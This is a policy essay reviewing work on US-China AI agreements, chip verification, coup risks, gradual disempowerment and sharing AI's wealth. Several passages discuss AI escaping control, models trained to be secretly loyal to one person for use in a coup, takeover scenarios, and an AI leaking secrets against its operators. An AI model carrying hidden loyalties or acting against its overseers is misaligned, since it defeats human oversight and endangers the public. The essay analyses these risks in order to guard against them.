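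Even a workable threat of sabotage might not last. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that labs would need enough security to keep out criminals and terrorists but too little to keep out foreign spies and saboteurs. The balance would also shift as training came to need fewer chips. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the threat works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, so one leader who has not understood it could start a war. Wildeford rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. He and Oscar Delaney have also questioned whether countries only months apart in AI could gain a decisive lead over each other.

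Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these dangers come from the race itself, since frightened states may attack one another whether or not anyone has a theory about it. This is true, and it makes talks about red lines worthwhile, but it does not show that threats of attack would keep the peace.

Some researchers at RAND would rather reduce the fear. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become resilient enough to survive a rival's breakthrough, rather than try to win or restrict the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a mix of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In the game with four outcomes, resilience raises the score for waiting while the rival races, so waiting requires less trust. Resilience would therefore help an agreement, even though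 Frelinger and Mueller do not rely on one.

### Agreements that held and agreements that failed

People who think rivals can cooperate tend to cite the nuclear test ban, the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the taboo on editing human embryos. Sceptics point to arms agreements that have collapsed.

| Agreement | What others could check | Who lost by complying | How long it held |
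|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban (1963) | Explosions in the air, under water and in space, from a distance | Nobody much, since testing moved underground | More than 60 years among its members |
| Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer (1987) | Production records, and the gases themselves in the air | Chemical companies, though the largest could sell substitutes | Nearly 40 years, with one large breach that scientists exposed |
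| Restraint on pregnancies from gene-edited embryos (2015) | Very little | A few researchers and would-be parents | Three years until the first known breach, and mostly since then |
| New START, on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons (2010) | Missiles, bombers and warheads, through inspections and exchanges of data | Neither side much, since the limits were equal | 12 years, until Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in 2026 |
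| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Uranium stocks and enrichment plants, with continuous monitoring | Iran, which gave up most of its enriched uranium for relief from sanctions | A little over two years after it took effect, until the United States left |

The 1963 test ban shows how quickly rivals can agree on something they can check. Talks had failed for years, partly because Washington wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Moscow offered three. That July, negotiators dropped underground tests from the proposed ban and finished the treaty in ten days. But each power then carried out more tests underground than it had carried out in total before the treaty. An AI agreement that covered only the largest training runs could succeed in the same limited way, while developers shifted to improving algorithms and working at smaller sites.

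The Montreal Protocol had two advantages that AI lacks. Companies could replace the banned gases at a tolerable cost, and outsiders could detect cheating without entering the country responsible. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Countries can't detect secret AI training by measuring the air. Aguirre's tool AI is the closest thing to a substitute, but while it would give countries many of the economic benefits, it wouldn't give them the military advantage that some of them want.

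Restraint on embryo editing has mostly survived with almost no inspection. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke it in 2018 and announced the birth of the edited twins himself, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The case suggests that scientific norms can hold when few people want to break them. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen embryos instead, and militaries don't expect gene-edited babies to give them an advantage in war. Companies that expect to earn trillions of dollars from superintelligence have a much stronger reason to break a norm.

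New START and the Iran deal failed for reasons that better inspections would not have fixed. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits before Donald Trump withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed them the following year. New START lasted through several crises but broke down over the war in Ukraine. Verification can show a government that its rival is complying, but it cannot keep either of them in the agreement. This is a serious problem for AI agreements, because Plan A needs about a decade of cooperation and the proposed bans need at least two decades. Chinese negotiators also know that a new American president can abandon an agreement the last one signed.

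### What inspectors could check today

An agreement on AI chips would require inspectors to make sure that monitored chips are used within the rules, that newly made chips go only to monitored sites, and that nobody has hidden a stock of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) assess these three problems separately in *How to Catch a GPU*.

Inspectors can already check monitored chips in a crude way, by confirming that the data centre is switched off. Checking what the chips are doing while they run is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty are still at the research stage, including meters built into chips, hardware off-switches and ways to prove what a training run did. So governments could verify a complete halt sooner than a slowdown, although they would have to give up far more.

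New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the special memory that AI chips use, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory, or halt production if tracking failed.

Plan A treats hidden chips as the hardest problem. Public sources trace about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner (15.7 million of 20.2 million). Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain untraced. Plan A assumes that two cooperating governments could locate 98.5% of all the chips, far more than public sources reveal.

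Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. How small a site inspectors must be able to find depends on the computing limit they have to enforce. The next table covers two limits, the 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft and the 10²⁷ FLOP that ControlAI and Aguirre propose, and assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

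| H100 chips at the site | What an outsider would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 4 months | More than 300 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | A large cooling plant on a small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to hide even with effort | 3 hours | 4 months |

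A site too small for satellites to recognise could therefore break the stricter limit in less than two weeks, but would need decades to break the looser one. The stricter limit leaves a wider margin for safety but is harder to verify. Better algorithms make verification harder still, because they lower the safe limit. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a state that tried could conceivably hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, as opposed to checking private companies.

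The International Atomic Energy Agency made this mistake in the late 1980s, when it concentrated on the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts how the agency then began to combine inspections with everything else it knew about a country, and recommends the same approach for chips.

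Their most promising method checks where a chip is by timing its replies. A server at a known location sends a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be much more than 1,000 kilometres away. Researchers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and at most $12.5 million a year for the servers. A cheat could defeat the check by using unusually fast lines or taking over a server. Chips stored in a warehouse do not answer, so the method cannot locate them.

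Random requests are a simpler check. The authorities pick a chip by its serial number, and the owner has a day or two to send it to a nearby American embassy. If an owner had secretly sold 5% of its chips, 60 requests would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. For the same chance of catching an owner who had sold only 1%, the authorities would need about 300. This works well for registered chips but cannot find unregistered ones.

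Counting servers is not enough either. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they showed inspectors dummy servers with real-looking labels and serial numbers, while one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm the identity of everyone who shows them round and to check that the machines run.

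### The political signs of 2026

The most hopeful development is that the two governments have begun to talk. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese statement that calls the same talks an "AI Dialogue". Trump's remark at the United Nations about winning superintelligence may also have been about AI in general.

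The two governments also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But neither side has promised to slow down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would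 happen after a warning.

The nuclear hotline is an encouraging precedent for starting small. Washington and Moscow agreed to set it up in June 1963, a few weeks before they concluded the test ban. It limited no weapons, but it gave both governments practice in dealing with each other directly. An AI channel will be less useful if the companies do not know what their own systems are doing. OpenAI, for example, could not have warned anyone about the Hugging Face hack before noticing it.

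Rival companies in the same country ought to find it easier to agree, but competition law is an obstacle. On 18 September, six days after the leaders of three AI companies seemed to agree on moderating the pace of development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers consider the leaders' public support for slowing down an illegal agreement. Whatever its merits, the suit gives executives a reason to avoid public statements that might build trust between them. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for talks about testing, but companies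 would face much less legal risk from a joint pause if the government ordered it.

Chip smuggling is a bad sign for verification, though less bad than it looks. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News. Export controls are especially hard to enforce because China gains when smugglers succeed. Under a treaty that China wanted, its police and customs officers would help find the chips. If China only pretended to want the treaty, smuggled chips would be the easiest to hide, because no register would list them as being in the country.

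Chip tracking has gained political support in the United States. In March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. Its supporters want to keep chips away from China, but Avellar and Grunewald think the same tools could later help monitor an international agreement. China might be less willing to accept equipment America designed for use against it, so the two countries would probably have to develop a version together.

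Progress on autonomous weapons has been much slower. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, a report in The Science Diplomat, says that experts have two years to draft a text and that nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The United States wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. An AI treaty that took as long would arrive around 2041. But the Geneva talks include many countries and concern weapons that several of them already use. Two governments could move faster, as the test ban shows, but only once both feared losing control.

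### What would show that agreement is feasible

Most of the evidence so far comes from what governments say, which tells a rival little. Several inexpensive actions would tell it more:

- Each government promises publicly to stop if the other verifiably does, as Anthropic has done for its own work. A leader who sees superintelligence as a prize would find such a promise risky to make.
- Each country lets the other's inspectors confirm for a month that one large data centre is switched off. This needs no new technology, so a refusal would be informative.
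- A government hides a few thousand chips on its own territory and asks its intelligence agencies to find them. The result would show whether secret services can do better than public satellite images.
- One side uses the alert channel to report an embarrassing incident within days, before journalists discover it.
- The two countries test location checks on chips that neither side can alter alone, and allow each other's engineers to try to defeat them.

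Several of these happening in 2027 would be good evidence that a larger agreement was possible. If location checks became standard on new chips and the two governments still would not exchange any inspections, the obstacle would plainly be political. The strongest evidence against an agreement would be technical. If a lab needed only about 1,000 chips to train a model that could automate AI research, a cheat could do the same in a building that looked like a supermarket, and inspectors could not rule that out however willing both governments were to cooperate.

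## Whether safety can be had without concentrating power

To find a thousand chips hidden in an ordinary-looking building, inspectors would need wide powers of search, and a government could turn those powers on its critics. Harris expects chaos if everyone has powerful AI and dystopia if only a few people do. Anyone who accepts both warnings has to look for measures that reduce one danger without adding much to the other. A good outcome also requires more than survival, since people could live through the arrival of superintelligence and have no say in anything afterwards.

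### Remedies that conflict

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly, and considers how it might have happened. Terrorists might have used AI for a catastrophic attack, AI might have escaped control, a few people might have taken over a democracy, or authoritarian countries might have come to dominate democratic ones. Barak expects things to go well, but if they don't, he guesses it will be a "hot mess" with no single cause.

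Measures against one of these failures can cause another. Reserving the best models for trusted users hinders terrorists but gives those users an advantage over everyone else. Publishing the models reduces that advantage but helps terrorists.

Barak's example of a hot mess begins with job losses that people blame on AI. Public opinion sours, and companies build fewer data centres and reserve scarce computing power for their most lucrative customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and stops the public release of new models, so only the labs and the security agencies have the best ones. China stops publishing its own models and starts a secret project. Eventually one side thinks it has a large but temporary lead, and strikes first. A chain this long is unlikely to unfold exactly as described, but a real government might defend most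 of the decisions in it.

Better defences can ease the conflict. Suppose each organisation with a frontier model has a 1% chance of letting it cause a disaster, and the chance of domination is 50% if only one organisation has such a model, 25% if two do, and so on. The table adds the two risks, first with these figures and then with defences that cut each organisation's chance of a disaster to 0.1%.

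| Organisations with a frontier model | Total risk with weak defences | Total risk with strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 50% |
| 7 | 14% | 8% |
| 22 | 22% | 4% |
| 100 | 64% | 10% |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Strong defences lower the risk and make it safe to share the technology more widely, raising the best number of organisations from about 7 to about 22. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* makes a similar point about open models, which guard against concentrated power but require robust defences against misuse. The organisations must be independent to be counted separately, so ten companies that one government can command may count as only one.

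Barak would keep restrictions narrow and aim them at risks that people can measure. He also opposes reserving dangerous models for national security and for research inside the labs. He considers these the riskiest uses, because fewer outsiders would notice a silent failure. He also thinks a company that trusts a model to train its successor should be able to make it safe for the public. This second argument doesn't quite follow, because a model could be perfectly honest with its developers and still help a customer make a pathogen.

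### How a coup could work

A coup needs soldiers who will fire when ordered to and officials who will carry out illegal instructions, and it fails if enough of them refuse. An army of obedient machines would remove that obstacle. *Liberty by Design* warns that if a country automates its military and executive branch without strengthening its checks and balances, "we may never be free again", and advises citizens to assume that they will one day elect a would-be tyrant. Barak's milder example is a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter", AI tax officials who would never leak, resign or blow the whistle if a government told them to pursue its opponents.

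Someone trying to seize power might not need to command AI systems openly. Somebody at a lab could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and the army and the ministries might install it as ordinary software. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo points out that a president could already be ordering secretly loyal models for use in a constitutional crisis, and the public would have no way to tell.

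The company that first built a superintelligence might not need the state. The AI Futures Project argues that if the company succeeded in aligning it, a handful of people would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would offer them various ways to proceed, some of which would amount to taking over the world. Aligning AIs to the wishes of whoever is in charge therefore prevents an AI takeover but makes a human takeover easier. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks this risk among the world's most pressing problems, but says there is great uncertainty about its scope and about what would help.

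One possible defence is to train AIs to refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power, which Barak finds thoughtful but expects to fail. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, but a model on a classified network has only the information its users give it, so it may not recognise a coup. Military customers will also press for models that refuse less. And Barak doesn't want an "AI Snowden" deciding which secrets to leak. These arguments are stronger against AIs that leak than against AIs that decline to act, because a model doesn't need to understand national politics to refuse to fire on a crowd.

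Barak would rather use AI to watch the government. Officials could show an AI monitor more of their secret files than they would show any person, because they can erase its memory afterwards, and nobody could hide wrongdoing from it by producing too many documents to read. He also wants legislatures, courts and journalists to have strong models. But a monitor can only report what it finds, so its report has to reach someone with the power to act on it. A government that writes the monitor's instructions could also leave out whatever it wants to hide.

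Kokotajlo relies on published research, which would let outsiders see what values a company had trained into its AIs. When his interviewer asked whether this would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, he answered, "Oh, I don't think it's enough."

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose reasons to attend to what people want. Voting and shopping still give people some influence, but that influence weakens as AI produces more of the wealth and more of what people read.

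The argument goes further than Drago and Laine's comparison with oil states, because it holds that when people lose influence in one area, they lose it faster in others. A company that employs few people can spend its profits lobbying for laws that favour companies like it, and AI-written media make the arrangement look normal. Every step may be legal, and some will be popular. Even well-aligned AIs might not prevent this, since each would faithfully serve a company or ministry that was becoming less responsive to the public.

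Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because factories needed literate workers who lived close together and could also organise strikes. This history gives some support to the fear that both could weaken once the economy no longer needs most people's labour, but they think that conclusion may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already supports large numbers of people whose labour the economy hardly values, above all the elderly, and they see no law of nature that would stop this from continuing indefinitely.

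Pensions are only a partial counterexample, because most pensioners once worked, most workers expect to become pensioners, and the state still depends on workers. No country has tested whether the same generosity would survive if almost nobody's work were needed.

*Against the Permanent Underclass* observes that industrial workers in the richer Western economies never became a permanent underclass, because they gained political power through unions and strikes. This supports Kulveit and colleagues more than it refutes them, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Barak has a better objection. He expects a democracy to respond if AI harms most voters, and dislike of AI already unites American voters on the left and right. He adds that this holds only as long as elections still decide who governs. Gradual disempowerment would therefore be much more dangerous if combined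 with a coup, or even with a leader who weakened the courts, than on its own.

### The surveillance objection

Scott Alexander argues in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that Plan A's chip regulations look more like the rules for Xanax than the "Orwellian dystopia" or "global panopticon" that several critics said they would create. Drug factories register with the government and accept inspections, pharmacies keep their stock secure, and a database records each sale. Doctors and patients find this infuriating, and it sometimes causes shortages, but nobody else notices. Chip factories, their big customers and data centres would have similar duties. Alexander guesses that chipmaking would go from being as regulated as the average American industry to being more regulated than 95% of them.

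Phones and laptops would stay outside the system at first. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on them would take 5–10% of all the phones and laptops in the world, and no government could secretly assemble that many. If production of consumer devices were on track to roughly double, governments might have to tax the devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

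Alexander also argues that people already accept worse intrusions on their privacy. In January 2026, the Trump administration required chipmakers to check the identity of certain customers, and hardly anyone complained. OpenAI employees once debated whether to report a user's violent chats to the police. They did not report them, and the user later killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would stop companies from keeping consumers' conversations, which might leave people with more privacy than they have now.

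That promise may be hard to keep. Barak thinks that deleting everything becomes risky once a chatbot can help someone make a weapon, and proposes that AI monitors read the conversations under strict rules about what they may report. Kokotajlo imagines an auditing program that examines a person's files, answers a single question, such as whether the person is a terrorist, and then deletes itself. Both ideas would protect people from curious officials, but not from a government that told the AI to report who had attended a protest.

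Alexander concedes that Plan A would restrict freedom. Its largest restriction is a ban on training new open-weight models after 2030. The plan relies on a duty to publish research to keep power dispersed, and it forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. But Alexander worries that a less idealistic government could pass the ban without the duty to publish. This is a serious problem because the safeguards against concentrated power cost powerful companies money, while the ban protects them from competition.

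His defence also covers only Plan A. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research as well as chips, whereas the rules for Xanax don't stop chemists from studying sedatives. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, expects that slowing progress tenfold under a global shutdown would take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance". So the objection is weak against counting chips in large data centres but much stronger against restricting research.

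### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in the United States has already raised the question of who decides how governments use powerful AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

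The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The worry is reasonable, because a company that can alter a model's behaviour could also give it a secret loyalty or disable it during a war. But an army that accepts no conditions from its suppliers is limited only by law, and Barak notes that existing laws do not account for what AI can do with personal data.

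Elected leaders have a better claim than company executives to decide how a country fights. They have a much weaker claim to decide whether they may watch the people who elect them, and an independent supplier's refusal matters most in that case. Congress could settle both questions by writing the limits into law. Until it does, the public depends on a private company's scruples, which another company may not share.

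A supplier's conditions also have little effect if it cannot see what its customers do. The US military's Maven targeting system reportedly ran Claude during the war with Iran. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a school in Minab.

### Problems that alignment would leave

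Many people who expect superintelligence think that everything depends on alignment. If it fails, people lose control for good, and if it succeeds, AI will solve the remaining problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this is wrong, because a century of technical progress in a decade would raise many other questions whose answers are hard to reverse:

- whether the people who control superintelligence use it to rule everyone else;
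- how to survive new weapons, such as drone swarms and perhaps nanotechnology;
- what rights digital minds should have, if some of them deserve moral consideration;
- who may claim resources in space;
- whether AI helps the public to reason or makes it easier to mislead.

Aligned AI could help with many of these problems, but some will arrive before it does, and some solutions are available only before it arrives. For example, two companies that each expect an even chance of winning the race might agree to share power, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to agree.

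How much attention these problems deserve depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that people lose their freedom to other people if AI doesn't take over first. If the risk of an AI takeover is 90%, human tyranny adds only 2 percentage points to the danger. If the risk of takeover is 10%, tyranny adds 18 points and is the larger of the two risks.

Forethought's proposals include spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, building AI tools for forecasting and negotiation, and starting early on laws for digital minds and space. It also wants to make it more likely that the people with most influence over superintelligence are responsible and competent. That is a sensible aim when choosing leaders, but it would be dangerous to use it to justify giving them fewer rivals.

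### Sharing the proceeds

In Plan A's scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037. The government sells permits for compute and robots and divides most of the revenue among all adults as a citizen's dividend. *Introducing Plan A* puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes different figures from the scenario, $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035.

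The dividend is funded by the sale of a limited number of robot permits. In 2032, the scenario caps the United States at 80 million robots, a cap that grows about fourfold a year, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. If 60 million of the robots were new that year, their permits would raise $12 trillion, or about $44,000 for each American adult. The cap slows the economy to a manageable pace, and voters have a reason to keep it because it also funds their dividend. Adults in most other countries would get about $10,000 each by 2035, a hundredth of what American adults would get by then.

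People can have a large income without having power. Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing AI's wealth by how much control each gives people over the machines that produce it.

| Scheme | What an ordinary citizen controls |
|---|---|
| Gifts from the rich | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | A vote for the government that pays it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A vote for a government that is also a shareholder |
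| Universal basic capital | Shares, with their dividends and perhaps voting rights |
| Capital with a kill switch | Machines that the owner can shut down, as workers can stop work in a strike |

Plan A's dividend, like basic income, would make people rich but leave them dependent on whoever pays it. They could use the money to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho give reasons not to rely on that. Many people might save too little, and because widespread ownership also protects the owners' neighbours, individuals may buy fewer shares than society needs them to. Trammell and Ho offer the kill switch mainly to illustrate the principle, and they acknowledge that ways to destroy vital equipment would be immensely risky if implemented badly.

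*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that what the scenario does after the dividend would make inequality permanent. After 2040, everyone gets a claim to resources in space and can sell it, so those who were rich before AGI can buy up galaxies. Resources might buy extra years of life as well as luxuries, which bring less pleasure the more of them one has. Someone with a thousand galaxies could then live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. Something similar to the buying up of claims happened in Russia in the 1990s, when citizens sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply and a few people ended up with the companies. The essay suggests forbidding such sales, or allocating only the nearest thousand light-years now and leaving the rest to later generations. One reader replied that people might win the later allocations by cloning themselves.

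Alexander is less worried. In *Open Thread 415*, he calculates that after hundredfold growth, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people without savings as well off as they are today, and the American government already redistributes about 25% of income. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* calls capture by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between extinction and abundance. His arithmetic is a good reason not to fear poverty, but people who live comfortably on 1% of the wealth may still have no influence over those who own the other 99%.

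Actual proposals are much smaller. *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic announced a public fund with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. At the reported valuation of $1.5–2 trillion, the fund would be worth a one-time $220 to $300 per American. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress, proposed the dividend in April. For *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), CSAIP asked the public about 79 economic policies, and it sees no consensus about which are needed.

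Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) addresses both unsafe AI and concentrated power. Its signatories want off-switches for powerful systems and a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it. They also oppose AI monopolies, and want broadly shared benefits and democratic support for major changes to work and society. Signatories need to agree only with the "spirit" of these principles, which helps explain why the coalition is so broad. The declaration does not specify who would enforce the ban or what would stop the enforcer from becoming a monopolist itself. It also rules out legal personhood for AI, whereas Forethought would rather have institutions study that question before anyone settles it.

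### Signs that a middle course would last

A balance between chaos and domination is stable if small moves toward either tend to correct themselves. Suppose a lab has a six-month lead, and each year better AI lengthens the lead by 30% before publication, hiring and theft remove 20% of the lengthened lead. After ten years the lead is almost nine months and still growing. If those losses are 30% instead, it shrinks to just over two months. The gap between the best model inside any lab and the best one available to the public is therefore worth measuring every year. If it stayed at a few months through several years of AI-accelerated research, that would be good evidence that no single lab was pulling away.

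How governments respond to a serious attack would be another test. Barak's chain of events would look much less likely if they restricted models in a panic but restored access once defences had improved, and more likely if the emergency rules never expired. Courts and legislatures would provide evidence too. A single case in which a judge forbade a government to use AI in some way, and the government verifiably stopped, would be stronger evidence than many declarations.

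Exercises in which one team plants a hidden goal in a model and another searches for it would also work for secret loyalties. A high detection rate would be reassuring only if the team planting the loyalties had a government's resources and the auditors did not answer to that government.

Gradual disempowerment will take longer to judge. People can keep their power after the economy no longer depends on their work if, in a few countries, wages fall to a much smaller share of national income but voters still win larger benefits against the wishes of the companies that pay for them. The worst sign would be a year or more in which only labs and security agencies could use the most capable models, and nobody outside could find out what they were doing with them.
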